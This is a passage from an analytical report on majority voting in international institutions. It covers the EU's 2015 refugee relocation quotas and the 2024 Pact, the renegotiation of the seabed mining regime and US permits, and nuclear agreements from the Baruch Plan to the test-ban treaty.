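American economic power changed the outcome in both cases. In the 1980s, the United States used access to its fishing grounds to make outvoted countries follow the majority, although the IWC's voting rule alone would have left Japan free to continue commercial whaling. In 2025, it instead used access to its ports and markets to discourage countries from joining a majority, although the IMO's rule left states free to adopt the framework.

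### Whether port inspections could bind objectors

If the IMO does adopt emission rules, objecting states could weaken them further by attracting high-emission ships to their registries. Even a small state could do this, because a shipowner can change a vessel's flag within days. Whalers could not escape the moratorium as easily by moving their business to Norway.

Ports could close this gap. MARPOL requires its parties to give ships of non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own, and it treats a state that declines an amendment as a non-party for that amendment. A government that accepted the emission rules could therefore apply them to every ship that entered its ports. Inspectors in Rotterdam could ask the crew of a ship from an objecting state for proof that the ship had met the limits or paid for exceeding them, and detain the ship if the crew had none.

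Port inspections have worked for equipment such as the separate ballast tanks on oil tankers, which inspectors can see when a ship is in port. Emissions are harder to inspect because inspectors would need reliable records of all the fuel a ship had burned over a year. An objecting flag state might refuse to certify those records, or dispute a port's right to charge for fuel burned on the high seas between two other countries. A tanker that sailed only between Saudi Arabia and the United States might never visit a port that enforced the rules. Port inspections would therefore work best against ships that depend on access to Europe, China or other large markets that had accepted the amendment, and the governments there would have to be willing to face American retaliation.

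The European Union already charges ships for their emissions without an IMO vote. Since 2024, its emissions trading system has covered large ships of every flag that call at its ports, including half of their emissions on voyages to or from ports outside the EU. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the EU would have considered changing this system if the Net-Zero Framework had been adopted. While the IMO remains deadlocked, even ships registered in countries that oppose carbon pricing have to pay the EU charge or avoid EU ports.

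## EU refugee relocation: a binding majority vote that dissenters refused to carry out

EU governments cannot exempt themselves from a binding decision of the Council of Ministers by objecting to it, as countries outvoted in the whaling commission or the IMO usually can. A permanent court can rule against a government that ignores the decision and later fine it. EU members also share a budget and need each other's votes on many other laws, so a government that defies the majority may lose funding or support. The 2015 decision to relocate asylum seekers tested whether these pressures could make governments carry out a policy they strongly opposed.

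### Why ministers voted

Under EU rules, the country where an asylum seeker first enters the Union is normally responsible for the claim. In 2015 this rule put Italy and Greece under severe strain. EU leaders agreed in June to relocate 40,000 people from the two countries over two years, and governments were to decide by consensus how many each would take. Governments adopted the plan on 20 July, but each chose its own number, and their offers totaled only about 32,000.

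Irregular border crossings into Greece then rose from about 54,000 in May and June to 137,000 in July and August, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017). On 9 September the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed relocating another 120,000 people, with a fixed quota for each country.

The Commission relied on Article 78(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article lets the Council adopt temporary measures by qualified majority, after consulting the European Parliament, in an emergency caused by a sudden inflow of people from outside the Union. Ministers usually look for consensus, and Jean Asselborn of Luxembourg, who chaired the meeting on 22 September, said he would have preferred it. But ministers had agreed on too few places when they sought consensus in the summer, and the opponents objected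 to compulsory quotas as such, so they would probably have rejected a smaller number too.

The Commission had offered one of these opponents, Hungary, a large benefit. Its proposal would have relocated 120,000 people, including 54,000 from Hungary, which many migrants were crossing on their way north. Hungary refused to be treated as a frontline state. *The Court dismisses the actions brought by Slovakia and Hungary* (2017), the court's press release, explains that Hungary did not want responsibility for claims that belonged to the country where the migrants had first entered the EU. Ministers then removed Hungary from the list of beneficiaries and gave it a quota of 1,294 people to take in, about a fortieth of the number it could have transferred. The offer failed to win Hungary over because side payments work only if a government values what the others offer.

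The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the decision, and Finland abstained. Poland voted in favour, but its government lost an election the following month, and the new government refused to relocate anyone. The decision would have passed even if Poland had joined the other five, because the six together represented only about a fifth of the population of the participating states, and blocking a decision takes more than 35%.

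### Who took people in

The decision covered 66,000 people at first and another 54,000 after a year, according to the European Parliament's *International protection* (2015). In September 2016 the Council let governments use the 54,000 places for Syrians from Turkey instead. The first 66,000 places, together with the plan that governments had adopted by consensus, formally committed them to take about 98,000 people from Italy and Greece.

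States had relocated fewer than 28,000 people by September 2017, when the scheme was about to expire (Feore, 2017). The Commission's final count was about 34,700, roughly a third of the commitments. That count includes transfers completed after the deadline and some people whom Norway and Switzerland took voluntarily.

| Country | Vote in September 2015 | Commitment | People relocated |
|---|---|---|---|
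| Hungary | Against | 1,294 | 0 |
| Slovakia | Against | 902 | 16 |
| Czech Republic | Against | 2,691 | 12 |
| Romania | Against | 4,180 | about 730 |
| Finland | Abstained | 2,078 | about 2,000 |
| Poland | For | 6,182 | 0 |
| Germany | For | 27,536 | about 10,800 |
| France | For | 19,714 | about 5,000 |
| Spain | For | 9,323 | about 1,400 |

Hungary never offered a place. Poland and the Czech Republic offered some at first but then stopped cooperating, according to ECRE, a network of refugee organisations. PILA's *CJEU says Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic violated EU law* (2020) reports that the Czech government offered 50 places and took 12 people.

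A government's vote was a poor guide to how much of its quota it filled. Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia together left about 11,000 places unfilled, only around a sixth of the total shortfall. Most of the rest came from countries that had voted for the decision. Romania voted against it but filled a slightly larger share of its quota than Spain, which had voted for it. Finland abstained and filled nearly all of its quota.

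Relocation was slow for several reasons besides reluctance. Italy and Greece took time to register applicants, and receiving countries ran their own security checks. The scheme was also open only to nationalities whose asylum claims succeeded at least 75% of the time across the EU. Barbara Spinelli, a member of the European Parliament quoted by The Left (2017), said that "discriminatory criteria" had crippled relocation.

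Far fewer people reached Greece after the EU made a deal with Turkey in March 2016, and those who arrived later could not join the scheme. By late 2017, according to the Commission, governments had relocated more than 90% of the eligible people who had registered. Some of the 98,000 places would therefore have stayed empty even if every government had cooperated, but this does not excuse a government that offered no places while eligible people were still waiting.

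### The two court cases

In December 2015, Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision, and Poland's new government supported them. They argued that the vote was improper because EU leaders had promised in June to proceed by consensus. In September 2017 the court ruled that this promise applied only to the earlier plan for 40,000 people, and that leaders could not change the treaties' voting rules in any case.

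The challengers also argued that the Council needed a unanimous vote because it had amended the Commission's proposal. The court disagreed, since two commissioners had approved the changes on the Commission's behalf.

Their other main argument was that relocation was a poor response to the crisis. The court judged the scheme by what the Council knew in 2015, not by its later results. It attributed the low number of relocations partly to some governments' lack of cooperation, which it said the Council could not have foreseen. That last claim is debatable, because four governments had just voted against the scheme.

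Slovakia promised to respect the judgment, while the Hungarian and Polish prime ministers said they would not change their policies, according to the Montesquieu Instituut, a Dutch research institute. Despite its promise, Slovakia took no one beyond the 16 people it had already taken by then, but the Commission did not sue it.

The Commission began formal proceedings against Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic only in June 2017. It took them to court that December, three months after the scheme had expired. In *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that all three had broken EU law. Each government had to state at least every three months how many people it could take.

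The three governments said they were protecting public order and internal security. The 2015 decision allowed a country to refuse a particular person if it had reasonable grounds to consider them dangerous, but the court held that this did not entitle a government to stop taking part altogether. Kirst (2020), in *Protecting the Formal Rule of Law in the EU’s Asylum Policy*, called the judgment seminal. It settled that governments have a legal duty of solidarity to each other.

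The three governments had to pay legal costs but were not fined. In a case like this, the first judgment only establishes the breach, and the Commission can ask for a fine if the government then fails to comply with that judgment. By April 2020 the scheme had been over for two and a half years, so the three governments could no longer relocate anyone under it.

EU penalties can be much heavier when a breach continues. In 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of non-compliance, for not carrying out another 2020 judgment on its treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. Hungary had still not complied by the end of 2025.

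### The 2024 Pact on Migration and Asylum

Ministers have not imposed compulsory relocation quotas by majority vote since 2015. The Commission proposed a permanent system in 2016, but it stalled because governments wanted a consensus. That September, Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia suggested "flexible solidarity", under which each country would choose how to help.

The EU adopted much of this idea in the Pact on Migration and Asylum in May 2024. Each member's share of the effort depends on its population and the size of its economy. A member can take in relocated asylum seekers, pay money, or provide other help such as staff and equipment, and the law treats these as equally valuable. The Pact sets an annual minimum of 30,000 relocations or €600 million. A government can pay €20,000 for each person it declines to take in, European Newsroom explains.

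The Pact lets countries pay instead of accepting asylum seekers, which removed the obligation that the dissenters of 2015 had resisted most. Hungary and Poland still voted against the Pact. The choice also makes it harder to predict what the countries under pressure will receive. If most governments choose to pay, Italy and Greece will get money but must still house the asylum seekers and decide their claims.

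### The solidarity pools for 2026 and 2027

Each year governments contribute to a "solidarity pool". For 2026 they reduced the target to 21,000 relocations or €420 million, partly because the Pact did not apply until 12 June. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision on the establishment of the Annual Solidarity Pool* (2026) records that governments adopted the pool in December 2025 by qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it, and Cyprus, Latvia, Portugal and Spain abstained.

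Hungary and Slovakia were also the only countries that made no pledge. Paulic reported in *Most EU countries have advanced aid pledges under first solidarity pool* that Hungary refused to apply the Pact at all. Slovakia asked for a full exemption, saying that it had given protection to more than 175,000 Ukrainians since March 2022. Hungary's share would have been about 350 people or €7 million. It was already incurring a daily fine that added up to that amount in a week, so it probably did not refuse because of the cost.

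Lawful exemptions reduced the pool more than these refusals did. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2642* (2025) lists each country's share and pledge. Poland, Austria, the Czech Republic and Croatia did not have to contribute because the Commission had found that they already faced a "significant migratory situation". Their shares add up to almost 12% of the total, compared with less than 3% for Hungary and Slovakia.

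The remaining pledges also committed countries to less relocation than it appeared. Eight countries offered 8,921 places between them, according to EMN Belgium's *Belgium commits financial contribution to EU Annual Solidarity Pool for 2026*. But the decision lets a country count asylum seekers who have already moved there from Italy, Spain, Greece or Cyprus toward its pledge, if the two governments agree. In a statement attached to the vote, Spain put the "actual solidarity" at 962 relocations and €74.66 million. Subtracting the pledges of Germany, France and Cyprus from the total leaves 962. Cyprus was entitled to help from the pool and did not have to deliver its pledge, and Spain presumably expected Germany and France to count people who had already arrived.

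Spain's estimate was fairly close. Euronews' *EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026* (2026) contrasts that number with the Pact's annual minimum of 30,000. Most governments had still complied with the Council's decision, because the rules exempted them or let them meet their obligations in other ways. Spain had abstained for this reason, warning that such a weak first pool would set a bad precedent.

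Ministers agreed on the 2027 pool on 3 December 2026. They used the full 30,000 as the reference figure this time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026). Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Poland will contribute nothing, and Bulgaria will take 10 people. Euronews' *EU reduces migration solidarity to 11,000 relocations* (2026) reports that Italy, Spain, Greece and Cyprus will get less help than the Commission had proposed. The Council expects to adopt the pool formally later in December.

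### Whether the vote was a mistake

Donald Tusk, then president of the European Council, argued in December 2017 that mandatory quotas had been "highly divisive" and ineffective. The vote gave Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, a cause to campaign on. In his 2016 referendum on the quotas, almost everyone who cast a valid vote supported him, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The dispute also delayed reform of the asylum system for years. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, the governments that refused cared more about this issue than about any cooperation they expected to lose.

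But consensus did not work much better in the same crisis. Member states initially offered too few places under the plan to relocate 40,000 people, and the court found in 2020 that Poland and the Czech Republic had breached that plan too. Poland had supported both decisions, but a government's support does not ensure that its successor will agree.

Supporters of the vote can also point to the people who were relocated. Relocation helps Italy and Greece even if some countries refuse to take part, so no single dissenter could defeat its purpose. Without the vote, Germany and some others might have taken many of the same people voluntarily. Romania probably would not have taken as many, since it voted against the quotas.

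The case for blaming weak enforcement rests mainly on timing. The scheme lasted two years, and the Commission waited 21 months before starting proceedings. Earlier action might have produced a judgment, backed by the threat of a fine, while governments could still relocate people. This might have persuaded the Czech government, which had at least made an offer. It would have been less likely to persuade Hungary, judging by its response to the 2024 fines. In Hertie School's *2 Questions for Başak Çalı*, Çalı, a law professor, says that the law "is not enough when political support behind it crumbles."

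Most of the shortfall would have remained even with stricter enforcement against the countries that refused. To close the rest, the Commission would have had to put similar pressure on governments that had voted for relocation, including France and Spain, and the scheme would have had to admit more of the people stranded in Italy and Greece.

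## The deep seabed: a majority vote followed by renegotiation

After the relocation dispute, EU governments dropped compulsory quotas from their next asylum law. The developing countries that won a vote on seabed mining in 1982 went further, agreeing to rewrite their treaty before it took effect so that the countries that had rejected it would join.

The dispute was about polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie on the ocean floor and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that belongs to no country. By the 1970s scientists thought mining them was feasible, and the traditional freedom of the seas allowed anyone to do it.

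*Making Rules for Governing Global Commons* (Bräuninger and König, 2000) describes who stood to gain and lose from seabed mining. Only a few industrial countries had the money and technology to mine. Lower prices would help countries that bought the metals and hurt those that mined them on land. Most developing countries would get nothing unless they received a share of the revenue, so they argued that the seabed was the "common heritage of mankind". Mining companies also wanted a treaty, because no existing law gave them a secure right to a site.

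### The 1982 vote

From 1973 to 1982, the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea negotiated rules for seabed mining, as well as for navigation, fishing and coastal waters. Its members agreed in 1974 to vote only after exhausting all efforts at consensus. At the signing session, Nepal's delegate called consensus essential if the convention was to "receive the widest possible support", according to the UN record.

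Part XI of the convention created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and to do its own mining through a body called the Enterprise. Part XI also limited seabed production to protect mines on land, set substantial fees, and allowed the Authority to make private companies sell their technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries.

The United States and other industrial countries objected to these terms and to the Authority's voting rules. Its 36-member Council would decide most of the important questions by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority, and only a few by consensus. Blocking a two-thirds decision would take 13 votes if everyone voted, and Western countries could not count on having that many. The decisions would bind every member, without the right to object that members of the whaling commission have. A later conference could also have changed the mining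 rules for every party once three quarters of the parties had ratified the changes.

On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the conference adopted the convention by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea "No" From U.S. Burns U.N* (1982) reports that the American position disturbed even some mining companies. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted against the convention, but for other reasons. Israel objected to the standing it gave the Palestine Liberation Organization, according to JTA's *Israel and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*. Turkey and Venezuela had maritime boundary disputes with their neighbours.

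Supporters cast 97% of the votes, but the countries that abstained included the United Kingdom, West Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union. Bräuninger and König estimate that the countries that rejected the convention produced more than 60% of world output. In 1984, eight industrial countries agreed not to license mining on each other's sites. The eight included France and Japan, even though both had voted for the convention.

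### The 1994 agreement

By the end of the 1980s both sides had less reason to hold out. Metal prices had fallen, so nobody expected large profits from seabed mining soon, and fewer governments believed in managing world markets. The developing countries also faced having to pay for the Authority without most of the rich countries. They signalled in 1989 that they would renegotiate, and the UN Secretary-General began informal talks the following year.

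The result was the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to 0, with 7 abstentions. The agreement prevails wherever it conflicts with the convention, although its title suggests that it only puts the convention into practice. It ended the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and governments' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It also lowered the fees and removed the later conference's power to impose changes.

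The drafters wanted to avoid two competing regimes, so any state that ratifies the convention now also accepts the 1994 agreement. If a state that had already ratified the convention signed the agreement and said nothing more, it counted as having consented after 12 months, as under tacit acceptance at the IMO.

The agreement also could not take effect without some of the countries it was meant to attract. Forty states had to join, including at least seven that had invested early in seabed exploration, and at least five of those seven had to be developed countries. This condition was met in 1996. States could apply the agreement provisionally at first, which let the United States take part in the Authority until 1998 without ratifying.

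### Voting in chambers

The Council must now seek consensus on every question first. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision of substance needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, and a majority in any one of four chambers can block it. Three of the chambers have four members each: large consumers of the metals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of those metals. The fourth consists of the developing countries that hold the other seats.

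Three large consumers can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support. The drafters also reserved one of the consumer seats for the country with the world's largest economy in 1994, the United States.

Council members can use the chamber voting rule to protect mining as well as to block it. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a company's plan of work, the Council approves it automatically unless two thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two members of a four-seat chamber can therefore prevent the rejection of a plan that the other 34 members oppose.

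The Council cannot use this voting procedure for the rules on commercial mining. It must adopt them by consensus, as the 1982 text already required, so a single objection can block them.

### Which rules states should have preferred

Bräuninger and König tried to explain the 1982 vote and the later compromise by calculating which Council rule each state should have wanted. They assumed that governments care about a voting rule only because of the policies it will produce.

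The analysis started with the positions of 149 states on six issues, including who could mine and how to divide the revenue. A research project that advised the American delegation had coded delegates' statements from 1974 and 1975 on a scale from 1 (no regulation) to 10 (heavy regulation). For states that had not spoken, the project estimated a position from 26 economic and geographic characteristics.

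They then compared seven rules. Simple majority, two thirds and unanimity each came in two versions, with and without seats reserved for interest groups, and the seventh rule was two thirds with chambers. If a coalition has enough votes, the policy is a weighted average of its members' positions, and members whose votes are more often decisive count for more. If it does not, the seabed stays open to all. A state that prefers policy x* gets a benefit of U(x) = 1 − |x − x*|/9 from policy x, and its expected gain from a rule is

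ΔEU = Σ π(S)U(x(S)) − U(open access),

where π(S) is the probability that coalition S forms and x(S) is the policy that follows.

Under the formula, a state could want regulation and still oppose majority rule. Suppose a state prefers a policy of 4 on access to the seabed, which was roughly the position of many industrial countries. Open access, at 1, gives it a benefit of 0.67. If a majority sets the policy at 9, its benefit falls to 0.44, so it would rather have no regime. The same change raises the benefit of a state that prefers 10 from 0 to 0.89.

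| Council rule | Average expected gain | States expected to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, equal seats | 0.252 | 15 |
| Simple majority, reserved seats | 0.243 | 13 |
| Two thirds, equal seats | 0.019 | 15 |
| Two thirds, reserved seats | 0.018 | 13 |
| Two thirds with chambers | 0.014 | 13 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0 |

Of the 15 states that the model predicted would lose under majority rule with equal seats, 11 voted against the convention or abstained, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. The model classified 91% of all states correctly, but guessing that every state would vote in favour would have been right for 86%. The model also missed three of the four votes against, because it predicted that Israel, Turkey and Venezuela would gain. These errors are partly excusable because the three states' objections had little to do with mining.

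Adding the chambers to the two-thirds rule with reserved seats makes decisions rarer, which reduces both losses and gains, but it does not reduce the number of expected losers. On these figures, the new voting rule alone would not have persuaded the industrial countries to join, so the other concessions and the poorer prospects for mining must have mattered too.

However, the table probably understates how much the chambers' veto was worth to the industrial countries. To keep the model's calculation manageable, Bräuninger and König treated all coalitions as equally likely, as if each Council member tossed a coin. At least two thirds of the 36 members would then vote for a proposal only about 3% of the time. In the data, 107 of the 149 states took the most extreme position on access, so two thirds of a real Council might have voted against the industrial countries quite often.

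The model explains more convincingly why chambers were a workable compromise. It predicts that, on most issues, well over 100 states would rank simple majority first and unanimity last, while a small group, mainly of industrial countries, would prefer the reverse. That group would generally rank chambers second. Bräuninger and König call chambers the greatest possible concession to the minority that still let the Council act. But the model does not predict governments' stated preferences, since 146 states said they preferred some form of two-thirds rule.

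### Who joined

The Authority now has 172 member states, plus the EU, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). All 17 countries that abstained in 1982, or their successor states, have joined, but the four that voted against have not.

President Clinton's government signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention. Ratification needs two thirds of the senators, and the full Senate has never voted on it. Forethought tentatively concludes that the United States stayed out of the Authority because developing countries refused weighted voting. This is doubtful, because the Senate did not vote even after the American government had accepted the chambers, and opponents at home also disliked paying royalties to an international body. Weighted votes may therefore not be enough to bring a powerful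 state into an organisation, including the proposed AI bodies.

### American licences for the international seabed

In March 2025, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine the international seabed under US law. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up such permits. The company already had two subsidiaries with exploration contracts from the Authority, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. It could therefore stay in the international system while applying to the only government that offered permits outside it.

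The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, has certified The Metals Company's request to explore. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, complaining that NOAA had not published the relevant studies (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects decisions on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). NOAA has also advanced an application from a second company, Deep Sea Minerals (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

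The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that unilateral mining would violate international law, and members reaffirmed in July 2026 that only the Authority may regulate mining on the international seabed. The applications under US law overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise, partly for the benefit of developing countries. The American delegate replied that the US government had so far only announced that it had received applications.

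The Authority has no power over the United States, but it can act against its own contractors. The Council asked its expert commission to investigate whether any had broken their obligations. The Metals Company's two subsidiaries then sued the Authority. On 18 July 2026, the court issued its first orders, which guide the Authority's conduct until the dispute is settled (*Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

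Two days later, the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract. Under the 1994 agreement, it must do so if a contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control. Several governments said the extension did not prejudge the investigation. Greenpeace warned that companies might take the lack of consequences as permission, and said the subsidiary's data had already helped its parent company apply in the United States.

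The Authority also has no mining rules to offer as an alternative. In July 2025 the Council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations but was still far from agreement (Bottollier-Depois, 2025, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*). A year later it was still negotiating. By then, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a pause, and any of them with a seat on the Council could block the rules. Many contractors have slowed their exploration and blame the delay in adopting the rules. The need for consensus thus protects the seabed from mining under the Authority but also gives companies a reason to seek American permits.

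### What the renegotiation bought and cost

The developing countries gave up much of what they had won in 1982, including production limits and compulsory technology sales. They have lost little so far because commercial mining has not started, but the weaker terms will matter more if it does.

In return, they broke up a group that could have become a rival regime. Of the eight countries that agreed in 1984 to respect each other's sites, all but the United States now belong to the Authority. Some former dissenters now defend the system. Spain abstained in 1982, but in July 2026 it joined France in arguing that mining without the Authority's approval is outside international law. Falling metal prices probably made the dissenters more willing to join, but their long refusal to accept the original terms suggests that the concessions were necessary.

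Whether the Authority can manage without the United States depends on what its members want from it. They can share the revenue from mines they license themselves, even if an American company mines elsewhere and pays them nothing. But a single government can end a worldwide pause on mining by issuing permits.

The members still have some influence over American mining. The convention forbids them to recognise any title to minerals taken from the international seabed outside its rules. If they enforced this, a company with an American permit might struggle to find ports, processing plants and buyers in their countries. But governments that want cheap nickel and cobalt, or fear American retaliation, may choose not to check where the metal came from.

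## Nuclear agreements adopted without the consent of states they needed

The seabed treaty's supporters could set up their authority without the United States because they could still license their own mines. An agreement to limit nuclear weapons achieves much less without the states that have them or could soon build them. In 1946, 1996 and 2017, governments voted for such agreements without the support of states they needed, and none of these votes has brought in all of those states.

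### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling nuclear energy and eliminating nuclear weapons. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. In June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

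Baruch also wanted to remove the veto over punishing violations. Otherwise, a permanent member of the Security Council that secretly built a bomb could have vetoed any UN response. Baruch insisted on this, according to the *New York Herald Tribune* report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The American experts whose work he started from had relied on early warning instead of proposing to remove the veto. The authority would spread its plants over several countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, the others would know and could start building bombs too.

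The Soviet Union wanted states to first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. It also wanted to keep the Security Council veto over any control system. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspectors had access to Soviet territory, while the Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

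Baruch kept pressing for a vote. On 20 December the commission approved the plan in principle by 10 to 0, with Poland abstaining, after the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, withdrew from the discussion (The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for US atomic control approved* (1946)). On 30 December it approved its full report, again by 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That evening the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home a summary of Gromyko's objections. He argued that the control system would not sit clearly within the Security Council, that the veto proposal amounted to revising the UN Charter, and that a ban on nuclear weapons should come first.

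The commission's vote was only a recommendation, and Time magazine pointed out that week that the next two stages would require unanimity. In March 1947 the Security Council unanimously asked the commission to keep working, but in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that November by 40 to 6, but this vote was not binding either. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in August 1949.

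A compromise on the veto might not have saved the plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Removing the veto would also have changed less than Baruch implied, because punishing a great power for building a bomb could have meant war under any voting rule.

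But the demand gave the Soviet Union good reason to refuse. It had just lost a vote 10 to 0 and could expect to lose later ones, including votes on whether to punish it. In Maggi and Morelli's model, a member in this position has the least reason to accept majority decisions.

### Moving the test ban to the General Assembly

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. India had called for an end to testing as early as 1954, but it rejected the final draft. It objected that the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear-armed states to disarm and could not take effect unless India ratified it. In August 1996 India stopped the conference from adopting the text or sending it to the General Assembly.

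India could block the treaty at the conference but not in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Australia submitted the same text to the Assembly as a draft resolution, and on 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against.

This manoeuvre works best when the negotiators have almost finished, because any member of the Assembly can propose amendments, and agreement on a half-settled text could collapse. It changes only how governments adopt a treaty. What happens after adoption depends largely on the conditions for entry into force, as the Arms Trade Treaty shows.

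Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference in March 2013 that required consensus. The General Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty could take effect once any 50 states ratified it, and it did so in December 2014. Russia and the United States, two of the largest arms exporters, have never ratified it. Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also want the General Assembly to adopt it by vote if consensus fails.

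### The 44 states that must ratify

The test ban treaty has a much stricter condition for entry into force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The United Kingdom, China and Russia insisted on a demanding clause because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. The General Assembly vote overcame India's veto on adoption, but the clause let India, or any of the other 43 states, keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

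Nine of the 44 states have either not ratified the treaty or withdrawn their ratification. Ukrainska Pravda's *Head of nuclear test ban body issues warning to US and Russia* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea as never having signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the Trump administration has said it will not ask the Senate again, according to the Arms Control Association (2025), an American group that supports the treaty.

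India was the only one of these nine states to vote against the treaty in 1996, so support for adoption was a poor guide to which states would ratify it. The United States likewise supported the adoption of the Kyoto Protocol but did not ratify it.

Almost every other country has joined. The treaty has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. The states that have ratified meet regularly to encourage the rest to do so. In a September 2025 declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the missing states.

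They cannot easily get around the clause, since the treaty's amendment procedure applies only after it has entered into force. They could make a separate agreement to apply the treaty among themselves, much as governments changed the seabed rules in 1994, but this would leave out the states most likely to test nuclear weapons.

### Testing since 1996

Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). That is about 40 a year from 1945 to 1996. Since the General Assembly vote, governments have announced tests on ten days. India and Pakistan each tested on two days in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty.

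The treaty explains only part of the halt in testing. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. All three already had working designs, and American officials have since concluded that they can keep the US arsenal reliable without explosions. Downs and colleagues would call the agreement shallow for those states, because it required them only to continue what they were already doing.

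China is better evidence that the treaty made a difference, because it tested until July 1996, less than two months before the vote, and then stopped. India's behaviour also changed. After other governments condemned India and Pakistan for their 1998 tests, both countries quickly announced moratoriums. India still refuses to sign the treaty but has not tested since, though it had already carried out the tests it wanted.

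The delay in entry into force matters most when someone suspects a small secret test. More than 300 certified facilities already monitor for explosions and sample the air, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. A party could then request an inspection, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed. The suspected state could not veto it, though this limit on vetoes is narrower than the one Baruch wanted.

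The United States now alleges that China carried out such a test on 22 June 2020. According to AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026), American officials estimate its force at 10 tonnes of explosive, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. China calls the accusation "entirely unfounded". The Arms Control Association considers the available seismic data inconclusive.

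### American and Russian statements in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, told The Insider that this was not a clear order to resume nuclear explosions. A week later, President Putin asked Russian officials for proposals on possible tests (AP, *Putin tells officials to submit plans for possibly resuming nuclear tests*, 2025). He also said that Russia did not plan to abandon its obligations under the treaty and would test only if another state did so first (CSIS, *Russia's Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling*).

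In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a senior American arms control official, said the United States would return to nuclear testing and Trump would decide when. He ruled out huge atmospheric explosions like those of the 1950s and said the standard for American tests would be what China and Russia were already doing. Russia's ambassador in Geneva warned of a "domino effect".

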